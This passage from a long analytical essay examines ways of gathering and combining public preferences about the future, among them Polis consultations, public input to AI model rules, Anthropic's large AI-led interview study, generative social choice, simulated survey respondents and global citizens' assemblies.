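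Five demands to world leaders had the support of at least 90% of each group, and five messages to people in the region had the support of at least 84%. The problem of the two unusual party members doesn't affect these figures, because support was high in every group and the vote was complete. However, the figures describe peacebuilders who chose to take part, not Israelis and Palestinians in general.

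Participants also ranked the five messages by importance, and the ranking differs from the order of agreement. The demand to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements came second, but bridging alone would have put it last, because agreement in its least favourable group was 84%, the lowest of the five. The call to recognise both peoples' right to self-determination had the highest such figure, 96%, but ranked fourth. For this reason, *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that a search for consensus should consider how much an issue matters as well as how many people approve. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues add that groups agree more easily on vague statements than on concrete ones, so a score based only on agreement may favour harmless remarks.

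The separate dialogues did include a question about visions of the future. Israeli Jews proposed two democratic countries that cooperate on security and the economy, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza proposed an independent Palestinian state. The published visions include no dates. The demands went into a joint letter for the alliance's advocacy work, but the study does not trace any government decision to that letter.

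### Global Dialogues

In 2025, over 6,000 people in 70 countries took part in seven rounds of the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues. Most of the published results cover present or near-future topics, such as trust in chatbots, emotional attachment to them and the availability of jobs over the next decade. For example, 58% of participants trusted AI chatbots more than they trusted their elected representatives.

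The eighth round, in 2026, came closer to asking about the long-run future. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 1,041 people in 64 countries imagined a future in which AI handles most tasks. They chose between a society that guarantees everyone a job, with shorter hours and better conditions, and one that guarantees everyone an income. The guaranteed job was the choice of 52%, and the guaranteed income of 39%. The question gave no date, so it's unclear whether people were thinking of their own careers or their great-grandchildren's.

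Supporters of guaranteed jobs wrote that work provides purpose and company, and about 60% of raters agreed with such statements. Warnings that a guaranteed income would make people lazy were much more divisive. One was accepted by 10% of Buddhist participants and 75% of those in Indonesia, though some of these groups must be small, since the whole round had about a thousand people. People who choose guaranteed jobs for such different reasons may well disagree about a future in which people find purpose without paid work.

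The statement with the highest overall agreement in the write-up, 72%, came from an undecided participant, who called the choice difficult because an income brings freedom while work often brings purpose and social connection. The statement describes the dilemma fairly but doesn't help a government choose which society to build.

The project shares its results with companies and researchers. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes the sixth round, in which about eight in ten people wanted AI agents to ask permission before acting in high-stakes matters such as handling money. The findings informed a forum on AI agents that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab convened with Meta, PayPal and other companies. More than 500 people from 30 countries entered the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues Challenge*, using the open data to make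 games, films, poems and tests for AI models. None of these accounts mentions a law or product that changed as a result.

### From public input to the rules of an AI model

In 2023, Anthropic used Polis to let members of the public write principles for a language model. Anthropic's policy brief *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) reports that the participants were a roughly representative sample of 1,000 US adults. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles in plain language, and then trained a model to follow it.

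Votes had a more direct effect here than in most consultations, and the brief says that public input can improve a model's behaviour. But the public was deciding how a chatbot should behave, not what the world should be like in 2200. The experiment also didn't become the normal procedure, since a small internal team wrote Claude's 2026 constitution.

OpenAI tried a different method for its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranking four possible replies to each prompt and explaining their choices. A language model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. If this figure counts pairs of replies, random rankings would have agreed 50% of the time.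 The model had already been trained on human preference data, which may have raised agreement for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

Disagreements centered on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a language model turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company revised its guidelines on political content. The public influenced the rules of a widely used product, but the company had chosen all the prompts and replies, and participants never voted on the final changes. They judged individual replies, so their answers are about how a chatbot should behave, not about the long-run future. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in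 this kind of public feedback.

### Who supplies the columns

Organisers have a great deal of influence over the items in a collective response system, even though it is meant to let participants decide them. In the conversations Gelauff studied, organisers wrote a median of 23 opening statements per conversation, while only about 16% of participants wrote anything. Organisers also rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted, although the share was much lower in a typical conversation than in a few large ones. Some rejections do no harm, such as those in the Uber consultation, where moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. But Polis does not tell people what happened to their statements, so they cannot challenge a decision.

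The question participants are asked affects which statements they write. Small and colleagues warn that narrow questions produce conversations with little variety. Someone whose greatest wish is an end to malaria is unlikely to mention it when asked how AI agents should handle money. A table built from that conversation would have no column for malaria, and we couldn't tell from its absence whether people care about it.

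Early statements can also collect more votes, because people who arrive early can't vote on later statements unless they come back, and only about 8.5% of participants did. Early statements give later participants an idea of what to write about, too.

Polis itself then decides which statements get attention. It chooses the next one at random, but with unequal chances. Each statement's chance is in proportion to this weight:

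weight = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

Here a and p are the smoothed shares of voters who agree and who pass, N is the number of votes so far, and E measures how strongly the statement separates people on the map. The last factor favours new statements by starting at 9 and falling towards 1 as votes come in.

The formula favours statements that participants agree with. After ten votes, a is 11/12 if everyone has agreed and 1/12 if everyone has disagreed. Gelauff points out that, with E held constant, the popular statement is 121 times as likely to appear as the unpopular one. This saves time for organisers who want to find consensus, but it's a drawback for a will matrix, where a −1 is as informative as a 1.

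Among statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author, about 82% had more agreement than disagreement. The formula may be partly responsible, but people may also prefer to write things that others will accept. Because of a programming error, Polis gave all statements the same chance of being shown from March 2025 to July 2026. Researchers could test the formula's effect by comparing conversations from that period with earlier ones, if they can establish which conversations were affected.

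Polis also counts people as agreeing with whatever they write. Gelauff tested this assumption by using people's votes on other statements to predict whether they agreed with their own. In 18.5% of the cases where a prediction was possible, the prediction was that they disagreed. The predictions are rough, but some people may write statements they oppose to see how others respond. The table would then record the opposite of what they want.

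### Ten versions of one wish

The more statements a conversation contains, the more likely people are to repeat an idea already submitted. Organisers add to the repetition because they can't edit statements in Polis. To correct one, they have to reject it and enter a new version, which starts without votes. Gelauff found that 9.8% of the statements organisers added during a conversation closely resembled an earlier one by a participant, while only 0.2% resembled a later one.

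Every paraphrase of a wish adds to a future's score, so ten versions of one wish count ten times. When many people write down the same wish, this counts its popularity twice, because the ratings already show how many people share it.

Suppose 1,000 people each write down their greatest wish for 2200. Of these, 400 write that nobody should go hungry and 100 write that humans should settle other planets. Everyone then rates every statement, giving 1 to each version of their own wish and 0 to the rest. When the ratings are added up for each wish, ending hunger scores 400 × 400 = 160,000 and settling other planets scores 100 × 100 = 10,000. Ending hunger therefore scores sixteen times as high, although it has only four times as many supporters.

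Keeping only one version of each wish, or dividing each version's weight by the number of versions, would restore the ratio to four to one. Small and colleagues suggest preventing some duplicates by showing people similar statements as they type, so they can vote on one of those instead. The peacebuilding project merged repeated ideas afterwards.

All these remedies require deciding which statements are the same. "Nobody dies of old age" and "everyone can choose how long to live" overlap, but only the second includes a right to die when one wishes. Similar votes don't show that two statements mean the same thing. Nearly everyone might support both clean water for all and an end to malaria, so the votes on each would be almost identical. If an analyst merged the two statements, a future with clean water and no malaria would score no higher than one with clean water alone.

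### Choosing questions by their predicted answers

To get a wider range of items, Konya and colleagues would have a language model search a very large number of candidate questions and choose those whose predicted answers overlap least.

Suppose the candidate questions include "What do you want for your grandchildren?", "What would a good life be like in 2200?" and "Which decisions should machines never make?" The model might predict that people would answer the first two with health, peace and plenty of food, and the third with war, criminal sentences and medical care. It would then keep the third question and only one of the first two. Participants would answer the chosen questions in their own words and rate one another's answers, and the software would direct their votes to the cells with the least certain predictions.

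Konya and colleagues only sketch the plan, and its success depends on how accurate the model's predictions are. If people in rural Chad would answer the first two questions quite differently, but the model predicts the same answers, it will discard a useful question before anyone in Chad has seen it. Researchers could check this by asking one random half of a sample the selected questions and the other half randomly chosen candidate questions, then comparing the number of distinct wishes in each half's answers. They would need to include people whose views appear rarely in the text that language models learn from, because the predictions are most likely to be wrong for them.

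Questions with unusual answers are not always important. "What should pets look like in 2200?" might be selected because its answers would be unlike those to any other question, while a second question about peace would be left out.

Even with every duplicate removed from the table, the statements would still need to be weighted. If participants wrote ten different statements about life in space and one about hunger, space would have ten columns and hunger one. A future that realised all ten could then outscore one that ended hunger, even if everybody cared more about hunger. Konya and colleagues list how to choose a rule for combining items as an open problem, and note that existing work on combining people's preferences does not directly cover it. One option is to ask participants how much each subject matters to them, as the peacebuilders did when they ranked their messages, but then somebody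 has to decide what the subjects are.

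## Answers that language models infer from interviews, essays and demographics

Collective response systems still need people to rate each item. Someone who has talked about their hopes for ten minutes, or written a page about them, has given clues to how they would rate many items they haven't seen. Language models can use these clues to fill in the will matrix, either by coding answers, which means sorting what a person has said into categories such as "wants more free time", or by inferring answers on items the person has said nothing about. The less information a model has about the person, the more its inferences depend on what similar people usually say.

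### Interviews with 80,508 people

For a week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people accepted. Anthropic says that with its interviewing tool, researchers set the goals of a study, Claude drafts the questions and the researchers revise them. Claude then talks to each participant in their own language and adapts its follow-up questions to their answers.

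Everyone answered the same main questions. Claude asked what they had last used a chatbot for, and then: "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" It also asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and whether AI could develop in ways that would go against it. Classifiers built on Claude then read the transcripts and put each person's wish into a single category. Anthropic reports these shares:

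| What people most wanted from AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Better work, with AI doing the routine tasks | 18.8% |
| Personal growth or wellbeing | 13.7% |
| Help with organising daily life | 13.5% |
| More free time | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Solutions to problems of society, such as disease and poverty | 9.4% |
| Starting or expanding a business | 8.7% |
| Learning | 8.4% |
| Creative work | 5.6% |

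The other 1% described no vision. Each person's worries could fall into several categories, and people had 2.3 on average. The most common were unreliable answers (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Only 6.7% mentioned uncontrollable AI or human extinction, and about 11% had no worries.

The great advantage of interviews over questionnaires is that the interviewer can ask follow-up questions. Many people began by talking about productivity, but gave a different answer when Claude asked what being more productive would make possible for them. For one office worker in Colombia, being more efficient at work meant having time to cook with their mother. In interviews about the far future, follow-up questions could show why someone opposes ending ageing, which a rating does not.

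Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, doubt that a model can interview people as well as a person can. A human interviewer responds to tone and manner, and can consider how their own background affects what people tell them. Claude follows instructions, and Anthropic did not publish the ones that guided its follow-up questions. Participants may also tell a model less. Someone who grew up poor, for example, may find it easier to discuss debt with an interviewer who did too. But many of Anthropic's interviewees valued AI because it did not judge them, so some people may speak more freely to a machine. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to human and AI interviewers and comparing the answers.

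The usual argument for AI interviewers is scale. If the interviews lasted 10 to 15 minutes, as in Anthropic's (2025) earlier test with 1,250 professionals, human interviewers would have needed 13,000 to 20,000 hours. That is expensive but possible, since the World Risk Poll involves even more interviews. Finding people who can hold an open conversation in each of 70 languages would be harder.

### How accurate the categories are

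In its main account of the study, Anthropic does not report how often its classifiers agreed with human readers. For a different study of conversations with Claude from April 2025, Anthropic refined its classifiers until they agreed with human labels more than 80% of the time. Even a high rate of agreement does not guarantee that the shares are right.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 interviewees want AI above all to solve society's problems. The classifier recognises 80 of them and wrongly adds 90 of the other 900. It sorts 89% of the interviews correctly, but it reports a share of 17% when the true share is 10%. If it wrongly added only 20 people, its errors would cancel out and it would report exactly 10%. Readers therefore need to know how often a classifier makes each kind of error, as well as how often it is correct.

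The shares also depend on which parts of the interviews the classifiers search. They found concern about unreliable AI in 26.7% of interviews when they searched only the answers to the question about worries, and complaints that unreliable AI gets in the way of good decisions in 37% when they searched whole interviews.

### What people did not mention

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) acknowledges that results from open interviews depend on what people happen to mention. For instance, 42% of interviewees gave no clear sign whether AI had made them more productive.

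A survey from the same period suggests that interviewees left out much of what they care about. YouGov asked 51,993 Americans on behalf of Anthropic (2026) to pick their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. The most common choice, at 48%, was curing diseases such as cancer. In the interviews, only 9.4% of people had solving societal problems of any kind as their main wish. The samples and questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but the magic-wand question included the words "for you", which encouraged people to think about their own lives. Nearly everyone who asked for help with e-mail must also have wanted a cure for cancer. Similarly, 22.3% of interviewees raised jobs and the economy, while 64% of the Americans surveyed said they were worried about job losses when they saw the subject on a list.

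An analyst who enters these interviews in a will matrix should therefore leave the cell blank for anything a person did not mention. Suppose 100 people all want both more free time and a cure for cancer, but 90 of them mention free time and 10 mention the cure. If the analyst enters 0 for whatever a person did not mention, free time scores 90 and the cure scores 10, when each should score 100.

The interviewees were also Claude users who had volunteered, so their effective sample size may be tiny. About 23,000 lived in North America and only about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. They talked about their hopes first, which may have made the interviews more positive. The questions were about AI and mentioned no date, so people had little reason to bring up hopes for the distant future, such as cities on other planets in 2200.

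### Written opinions and generative social choice

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, go beyond coding and use people's written opinions to predict how they would rate new statements. The aim is to summarise many opinions in a short list of statements, called a slate, that gives each view space in proportion to its support. The language model has two tasks:

- Given one person's text and a new statement, it predicts how highly that person would rate the statement.
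- Given the texts of a group and a number r, it writes the statement whose r-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible.

If r is the size of the whole group, the statement has to satisfy even the person who likes it least, so it tends to include only what everyone can accept. If r is 1, the model may write something that only one person likes.

Suppose 100 people write about life in 2200 and the slate has room for five statements, so each statement represents 20 people. The model first writes the statement whose 20th highest rating is as high as possible. The process then matches this statement with the 20 people predicted to rate it highest. It repeats both steps with the remaining 80 people until everyone has a statement.

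Fish and colleagues prove that if the model performs both tasks perfectly, nobody can object to the slate in a certain way. With n people and k statements, a group may object if it meets three conditions:

1. It has at least n/k members.
2. There is some possible statement that all of them would rate at θ or higher.
3. All of them rate the statement they were matched with below θ.

A slate of statements satisfies "balanced justified representation" if it matches each statement with the same number of people, give or take one, and no group is entitled to object to it.

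Suppose 25 people in the example want above all to settle other planets, and would rate a statement saying so at 5. If all five statements on the slate are about health, and these people rate the one they are matched with at 2, they can object, because 25 is more than 20. If one statement is about settling planets and 20 of them are matched with it, the other five are too few to object. Even with this guarantee, up to 19 people who share a wish may have no statement that expresses it. If a slate of five statements represented 8 billion people, a view would need 1.6 billion supporters to be sure of a place.

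Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, explain why the matching has to be balanced. If nine people hold an opinion and one holds the opposite, a slate with one statement for each side would pass under an unbalanced matching, even though it gives one person as much space as the other nine. Balance requires the majority's opinion to take up nine-tenths of the text.

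### How well the predictions work

Fish and colleagues tried the process on abortion policy. They collected written opinions from 100 US residents, produced five statements and showed them to a new sample of 100. They then matched each statement with an equal-sized group from the new sample. Of these 100 people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

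The new participants gave these ratings themselves, so the 84% does not depend on the model's predictions. The result also shows that five statements drawn from one sample can represent the views of another. But Americans have debated abortion for decades, and a well-informed journalist might have written five statements that represented those views about as well. Few people have such settled views on how humans should live in 2200.

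Fish and colleagues report that the model accurately predicted people's preferences about statements they had not seen. Boehmer and colleagues call its performance reliable but imperfect, and work out how the guarantee changes when the model makes mistakes. In their version of the guarantee, a group can object only if it is at least d times as large as before and its members all rate their own statement more than b points below θ. With d = 1.5 and b = 2, a group in the example would need 30 members instead of 20. If they would all rate some other statement at 5, they could object only if they all rated their own below 3.

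The values of b and d depend on the largest prediction error for any person and any statement. If a model predicts Americans' ratings to within one point but those of people in rural Chad only to within three, the maximum error is three, which weakens the theorem's guarantee for everyone, including Americans.

Boehmer and colleagues also tested their system on drug reviews and on a Polis consultation about improving a city. It did better than four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality. But the people who wrote the drug reviews never rated the new statements, so their satisfaction was an estimate.

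The method is awkward for a will matrix partly because each statement is meant to express a person's entire view of the subject, while the matrix needs a separate rating for each feature. Fish and colleagues chose such broad statements because statements about single aspects would lead to a vague and inoffensive slate. But a statement about life in 2200 that covers health, work and government would be as hard to split into separate features as one of Tegmark's twelve scenarios.

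The model also has to read everyone's text before it can write a statement for them. If a million people wrote 100 words each, it would have to read 100 million words. Fish and colleagues prove that no practical process can avoid this much reading for every possible pattern of opinion. If opinions have a simple enough structure, however, the model can read only a random sample and still satisfy the condition with high probability.

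The first task, predicting one person's rating of one statement, fits the will matrix because such predictions can fill any cell. Revel and Pénigaud point out that processes of this kind infer a will matrix and use it to choose among the statements.

### People described by a few facts

Some researchers give the model only facts such as a person's age, education and income, and none of the person's opinions. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to a 2023 study in which Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short biographies based on real survey respondents. The model's answers varied with the biographies much as people's opinions vary with their circumstances, which the researchers called "algorithmic fidelity". This raised hopes that simulated respondents might stand in for people who are hard to survey.

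Neruda and colleagues tested the idea on the 2021 Czech parliamentary election. They gave four OpenAI models ten characteristics of each of 3,880 survey respondents. One respondent was a 43-year-old man from a village near Beroun who worked full time, had no secondary school diploma and was not very interested in politics. The models estimated each person's chance of voting and, if they voted, of choosing each party. If a model gave this man a 60% chance of voting and, if he voted, a 40% chance of choosing a particular party, he counted as 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 of a vote for it.

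The totals came close to the official results, and the models also reproduced the main political blocs. However, the models were trained on text written up to 2023 or 2024, which may have included the election result. Neruda and colleagues therefore prompted them for the result directly, without the descriptions, to check how much of it they could produce from training alone. No training text contains the result of a vote on life in 2200, so a model's success with a past election is weak evidence that it would accurately predict what people want for that year.

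Accurate averages can also hide large errors about individuals. Suppose half of a population rates "ageing is ended" at 1 and the other half at −1. A model that predicts 0 for everyone gets the average right but is wrong about every person, so a table of its predictions would make a divided population look indifferent. This error matters most to anyone who ranks futures by their lowest score, because the low scores would be missing from the table.

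According to Neruda and colleagues, Bisbee and co-authors showed that simulated answers can match the average of a real survey while varying much less. The researchers also estimated how opinions depended on characteristics such as age and education. Nearly half of the relationships in the simulated data differed significantly from the real ones, and in a third of cases they pointed in the opposite direction. For example, the simulated data might show older people supporting a policy more than young people do, when in fact they support it less.

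The errors are larger for some groups than for others. Neruda and colleagues cite research that found chatbots' opinions closest to those of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. Instructing the models to answer as members of under-represented groups did not remove the gap. In a study of European Parliament elections, predictions from demographic facts alone were poor, and their accuracy varied between countries and languages. Even political scientists find some groups hard to predict. Supporters of the Czech party ANO, for instance, are more alike in their cynicism about politics than in age or income.

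The Collective Intelligence Project has started to check such predictions around the world. Its research director, Zarinah Agnew, describes plans to use answers from Global Dialogues to test "digital twins", models that stand in for particular people or communities, by comparing their predictions with the real answers of each demographic group in each culture. On one question, 36.3% of participants overall said they had at some point felt that an AI seemed conscious or truly understood them, but the idea met with flat rejection in Arabic-speaking regions and much more openness in southern Europe. A model could match the global average and still mispredict the answers in both places.

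These checks have the same gaps as the Global Dialogues sample, so a digital twin could pass every test and still misrepresent most people in a poor country. Simulation would be most useful for the people surveys miss, but their real answers are not available to check it against.

### Debates between simulated citizens

Some projects also have simulated citizens deliberate with one another. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, compared such debates with real citizens' assemblies on twelve topics, including climate policy and health care. Groups of five language models debated each topic for two rounds. Before and after debating, they completed the same survey as the 407 human participants, rating arguments and ranking policies. The study included 1,980 runs, some without a debate, and its models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

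The models were about as polite and gave reasons about as well as people in a European deliberative poll, but they disagreed far less. Flechtner measured this as the average distance between two participants' survey answers. Among humans, the distance started at 18.8 and fell to 17.6 as they talked. Among the models, it started at about 6.5, a third of the human figure, and rose slightly. Groups that mixed models from different companies reached only about 9.5.

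A second measure tracked whether people who agreed on the arguments also came to agree on the policies. Human groups' scores rose by 0.099 on average, and those of models with detailed instructions on how to deliberate rose by 0.029. The models did best on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Their scores fell on health care reform in Switzerland and begging in Uppsala, Sweden.

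Low variety was to be expected in these runs, because all five models had the same instructions and none was playing a particular citizen. Flechtner therefore ran a smaller test of 60 debates in which each model received a profile based on one of five clusters of real participants. Variety at the start rose to 27.7, well above the human level. The models may have exaggerated their roles, but part of the increase comes from the design, because five people chosen from five different clusters would also disagree more than five people chosen at random.

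In the human assemblies, agreement grew more on policies than on arguments, while in the simulated ones it grew on arguments and hardly changed on policies. The result comes from only three topics and two models, so it needs repeating, but it does not support the idea that a simulated assembly can show what a real one would conclude.

Flechtner extends the criticism to generative social choice and argues that models are poor at predicting preferences on contested subjects. The evidence includes a 2025 study of 54 models and 526 people, in which the models' own rankings of policies matched their ratings of the arguments less closely than people's did. But those models had not read anything the people wrote, whereas Fish and colleagues' model reads each participant's opinion before predicting their ratings, which is a much easier task. The criticism applies more strongly to simulated respondents,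 where the model has only a description of the person.

### Speaking for people who have not answered

Asking people directly can fill only a small part of the table, whereas a model could predict a million ratings from a single interview. If someone proposes a new way of living in 2040, a model could also estimate what the people interviewed in 2025 would have thought of it, including those who have since died. Interviews might reach people who would never fill in a questionnaire but would be willing to talk for a quarter of an hour.

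The objection is that a table filled in with predicted ratings would attribute views to people who never expressed them. A predicted rating also fails the test that Konya and colleagues set for evidence of a person's will, because it is not an act by that person. Revel and Pénigaud recall Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise*, in which a supercomputer briefly interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who will govern the country. Even if the computer were always right, the other citizens would have no part in the decision.

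A partial remedy is to show people the ratings a model predicted for them and let them make corrections. Bo might see that the table lists him as favouring an end to ageing, and change the entry. This would give people some control over their entries, though many would probably accept a plausible guess without much thought. To find out how many, researchers could ask half of the participants for their own rating before showing them the prediction. People who cannot be reached would still be unable to object, and simulated respondents do not correspond to real people who could check the ratings.

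### Checking predictions about 2200

Researchers can check a predicted vote against an election result, and a description of present behaviour against a record of it. In Anthropic's 2025 test, for example, 65% of professionals said that AI mainly helped them with tasks rather than doing the tasks for them, while the split was almost even in a separate sample of actual conversations with Claude. The comparison is imperfect because the samples differed. Researchers can't check preferences about the long-run future in this way, because nothing people do today shows whether they want most of humanity to live off Earth in 2200.

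The best available way to check inferred answers is to compare them with real answers that the model hasn't seen. For example, a person rates 100 items about the far future, the model is given 80 of the ratings or an interview, and researchers compare its predictions with the other 20 ratings. The items should be new, because the model may have been trained on the published results of older surveys. The test should also include people from every group in the table.

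The scores need careful interpretation. If 95% of people want an end to hunger, a model that predicts "yes" for everyone will be right 95% of the time without knowing anything about them. A model has to beat that figure to show that it can tell people apart. Accuracy is also limited because people do not always repeat their own answers. If 80% of people give the same rating when asked again some months later, a model that predicts 72% of the ratings correctly is 90% as accurate as people are at repeating their own ratings.

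That last percentage can be misleading for questions people have never considered. If they choose yes or no at random, only half of them will repeat their answer, and a model that always predicts "yes" will also be right half the time. The model then scores 100% of the human level even though people have no preference on the question. A low rate of repeated answers is therefore a reason to leave the cell blank, even if the model's score is high.

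Hidden answers also only show whether a model can predict what people say now. To test its prediction of what Bo would want if he knew more about ageing, researchers have to compare that kind of prediction with the answers people give after learning about ageing and being asked again.

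## Deliberation before people answer

In deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies, people give their views after studying the facts, hearing opposing arguments and discussing the matter with others. The organisers hope to learn people's considered judgement rather than the first reaction that an ordinary poll often records.

### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the late 1980s. According to Democracy Technologies, organisers have since used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the usual steps:

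1. The organisers draw a random sample of the population.
2. Everyone in the sample answers a questionnaire.
3. Participants study briefing materials that present the arguments on each side.
4. They discuss the issues in small groups.
5. They put questions to experts who disagree with one another.
6. Everyone answers the same questionnaire again.

Participants in a deliberative poll don't have to agree on anything, since each person fills in the second questionnaire alone. The poll gives the will matrix two ratings per person for each item, but the organisers choose the items, a limit that Revel and Pénigaud criticise. In a citizens' assembly, a similar sample of people also hears from experts, but the members write recommendations together and vote on them. An assembly can therefore add its own items to the matrix, but organisers often publish only the vote totals.

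Questionnaires given only before and after deliberation can't show whether the facts or the discussion changed people's minds. A 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors helps to separate these effects because it included an extra questionnaire after the presentations and study materials but before the end of a three-day discussion. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports that language models given the records of real survey respondents reproduced neither that panel's starting opinions nor its later changes.

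### Meta's forums

In December 2022, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on bullying in virtual reality. *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* reports that more than 6,300 people from 32 countries took part over a weekend, in 23 languages. Fourteen survey organisations recruited them to represent the world's social media users, with the main exception of those in China. Software ran the video discussions, managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who had not spoken and stepping in when someone was uncivil.

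The participants rated 56 proposals on a scale from 0 to 10. These are some of the results for private spaces, which only members can enter:

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Give platform owners access to video from private spaces | 59% | 71% |
| Warn users who enter a space with repeated bullying | 76% | 85% |
| Make the creator of such a space take a course in moderation | 67% | 78% |
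| Make such a space less visible | 53% | 63% |
| Ban its creator from making more private spaces | 38% | 45% |
| Remove the space | 39% | 43% |

A shift in the share of supporters can look larger than the change in people's ratings. Support for access to video rose by 12 percentage points, but the average rating rose only from 6.8 to 7.3. If any rating above 5 counts as support, a person who moves from 5 to 6 adds as much to the share as one who moves from 0 to 10. The will matrix should therefore hold people's ratings rather than the share of supporters.

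Participants also answered nine factual questions, and their scores rose by about ten percentage points, but that doesn't prove that learning changed their opinions. All nine proposals for which the laboratory's announcement gives support before and after the deliberation gained support, whether mild or harsh. The arguments for acting may have been better, or a weekend spent talking about bullying may make any measure against it more attractive.

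A control group helps with part of this problem. Suppose support for ending ageing rises from 50% to 62% among people who deliberate, and from 50% to 55% among similar people who only fill in the two questionnaires. Something other than deliberation, such as a news story or having already answered the questions once, probably explains 5 of the 12 points, and deliberation explains the other 7. Meta's forum had a control group about as large as the main group, but the announcement doesn't include the control group's answers, so we can't do this subtraction for the table above.

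Some changes in people's answers after deliberation may only show that they enjoyed being consulted. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes online dialogues in which participants said, before and after, whether the public has useful insights to guide AI assistants on difficult questions. The share who said yes rose every time.

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024) describes a later forum in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States deliberated on how AI chatbots should treat their users. People who had never used ChatGPT were generally more cautious at the start, and much less willing to let chatbots be offensive. The views of users and non-users generally moved closer together.

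### Two assemblies for the whole world

The Global Assembly of 2021 asked how humanity should address the climate and ecological crisis. Its organisers used a computer to pick 100 random points on a world map, favouring densely populated places according to NASA data (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Eighteen points fell in China, 18 in India and five in the United States, while most countries had none.

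A community organisation near each point then looked for four to six candidates. A second lottery, among all 675 candidates, picked one person for each point so that the assembly would match the world's population in gender, age, education and views on climate change. About a third of the members had never been to school or had left before the age of 12, and online surveys rarely reach such people. Between October and December, the members met by video call for 68 hours. Local hosts supplied computers, internet connections and translation. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Global Assembly demands climate action*, the members issued a declaration calling on governments and people everywhere to limit global warming to 1.5°C, and some of them read it out at the UN climate summit in Glasgow.

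Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) found in their evaluation, *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, that the assembly's recruitment was less random than the map suggests. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between hosts and candidates, but some hosts, for practical reasons, recruited friends, colleagues or people from their language courses. Lockdowns ruled out knocking on doors in many places, and one host in Latin America considered it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street.

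Many members treated the assembly like a school. They saw the facilitators as teachers and looked for the right answers in the experts' recorded talks. Some facilitators also passed on their own opinions. The researchers interviewed only 13 members, mostly from disadvantaged backgrounds, but they saw the same pattern when they observed the sessions.

When recruited, 32% of the members said that climate change was not a global crisis, but the researchers found no denial of climate change in the discussions they analysed. These members may have changed their minds or kept quiet. They may also have had no firm view to begin with, since many members felt they knew too little about climate change to answer the recruitment question properly.

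The assembly's expert committee chose to focus on what could be done within five years rather than open a debate about the next twenty. Curato and colleagues suspect that this is one reason members hardly discussed replacing capitalism or ending economic growth. An assembly on life in 2200 would have to debate the long term instead.

A second global assembly, on food and climate, met between 17 January and 14 March 2026. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* reports that 105 people took part in 14 online sessions of three hours each. The organisers again drew points from a population map, but slightly favoured regions threatened by climate change. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* describes how members considered where they wanted the food system to go before working out how to get there.

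The members agreed on 22 "calls to action", each with at least 85% support. One would reserve three quarters of farm subsidies for sustainable practices. According to Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026), support for protecting forests and phasing down industrial animal farming shifted by 29 percentage points during the assembly, a net change of about 30 people. Rich Wilson, who wrote the article and is one of the assembly's organisers, takes the shift as proof that people reach such views by themselves when they have time and evidence. The figure doesn't show whether the evidence, the choice of experts or the other members persuaded them.

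Organisers have shown that people from dozens of countries can deliberate together, but they have mostly chosen questions about the next few years. Some researchers who evaluated the 2021 assembly have worked on or argued for a global assembly on genome editing, which could affect people for many generations. The Yahaba residents who planned for 2060 looked further ahead than either global assembly, but they spoke for one small town.

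### A machine that looks for common ground

Small groups need moderators, and nobody could moderate a conversation among a million people. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. A group, usually of five, went through these steps:

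1. Each person privately wrote a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model wrote many candidate statements for the group as a whole.
3. Another model read each person's paragraph and predicted how that person would rank the candidates. The program combined the predicted rankings, as in an election, and showed the group the leading statements.
4. People ranked these statements themselves, and each wrote a critique of the winner.
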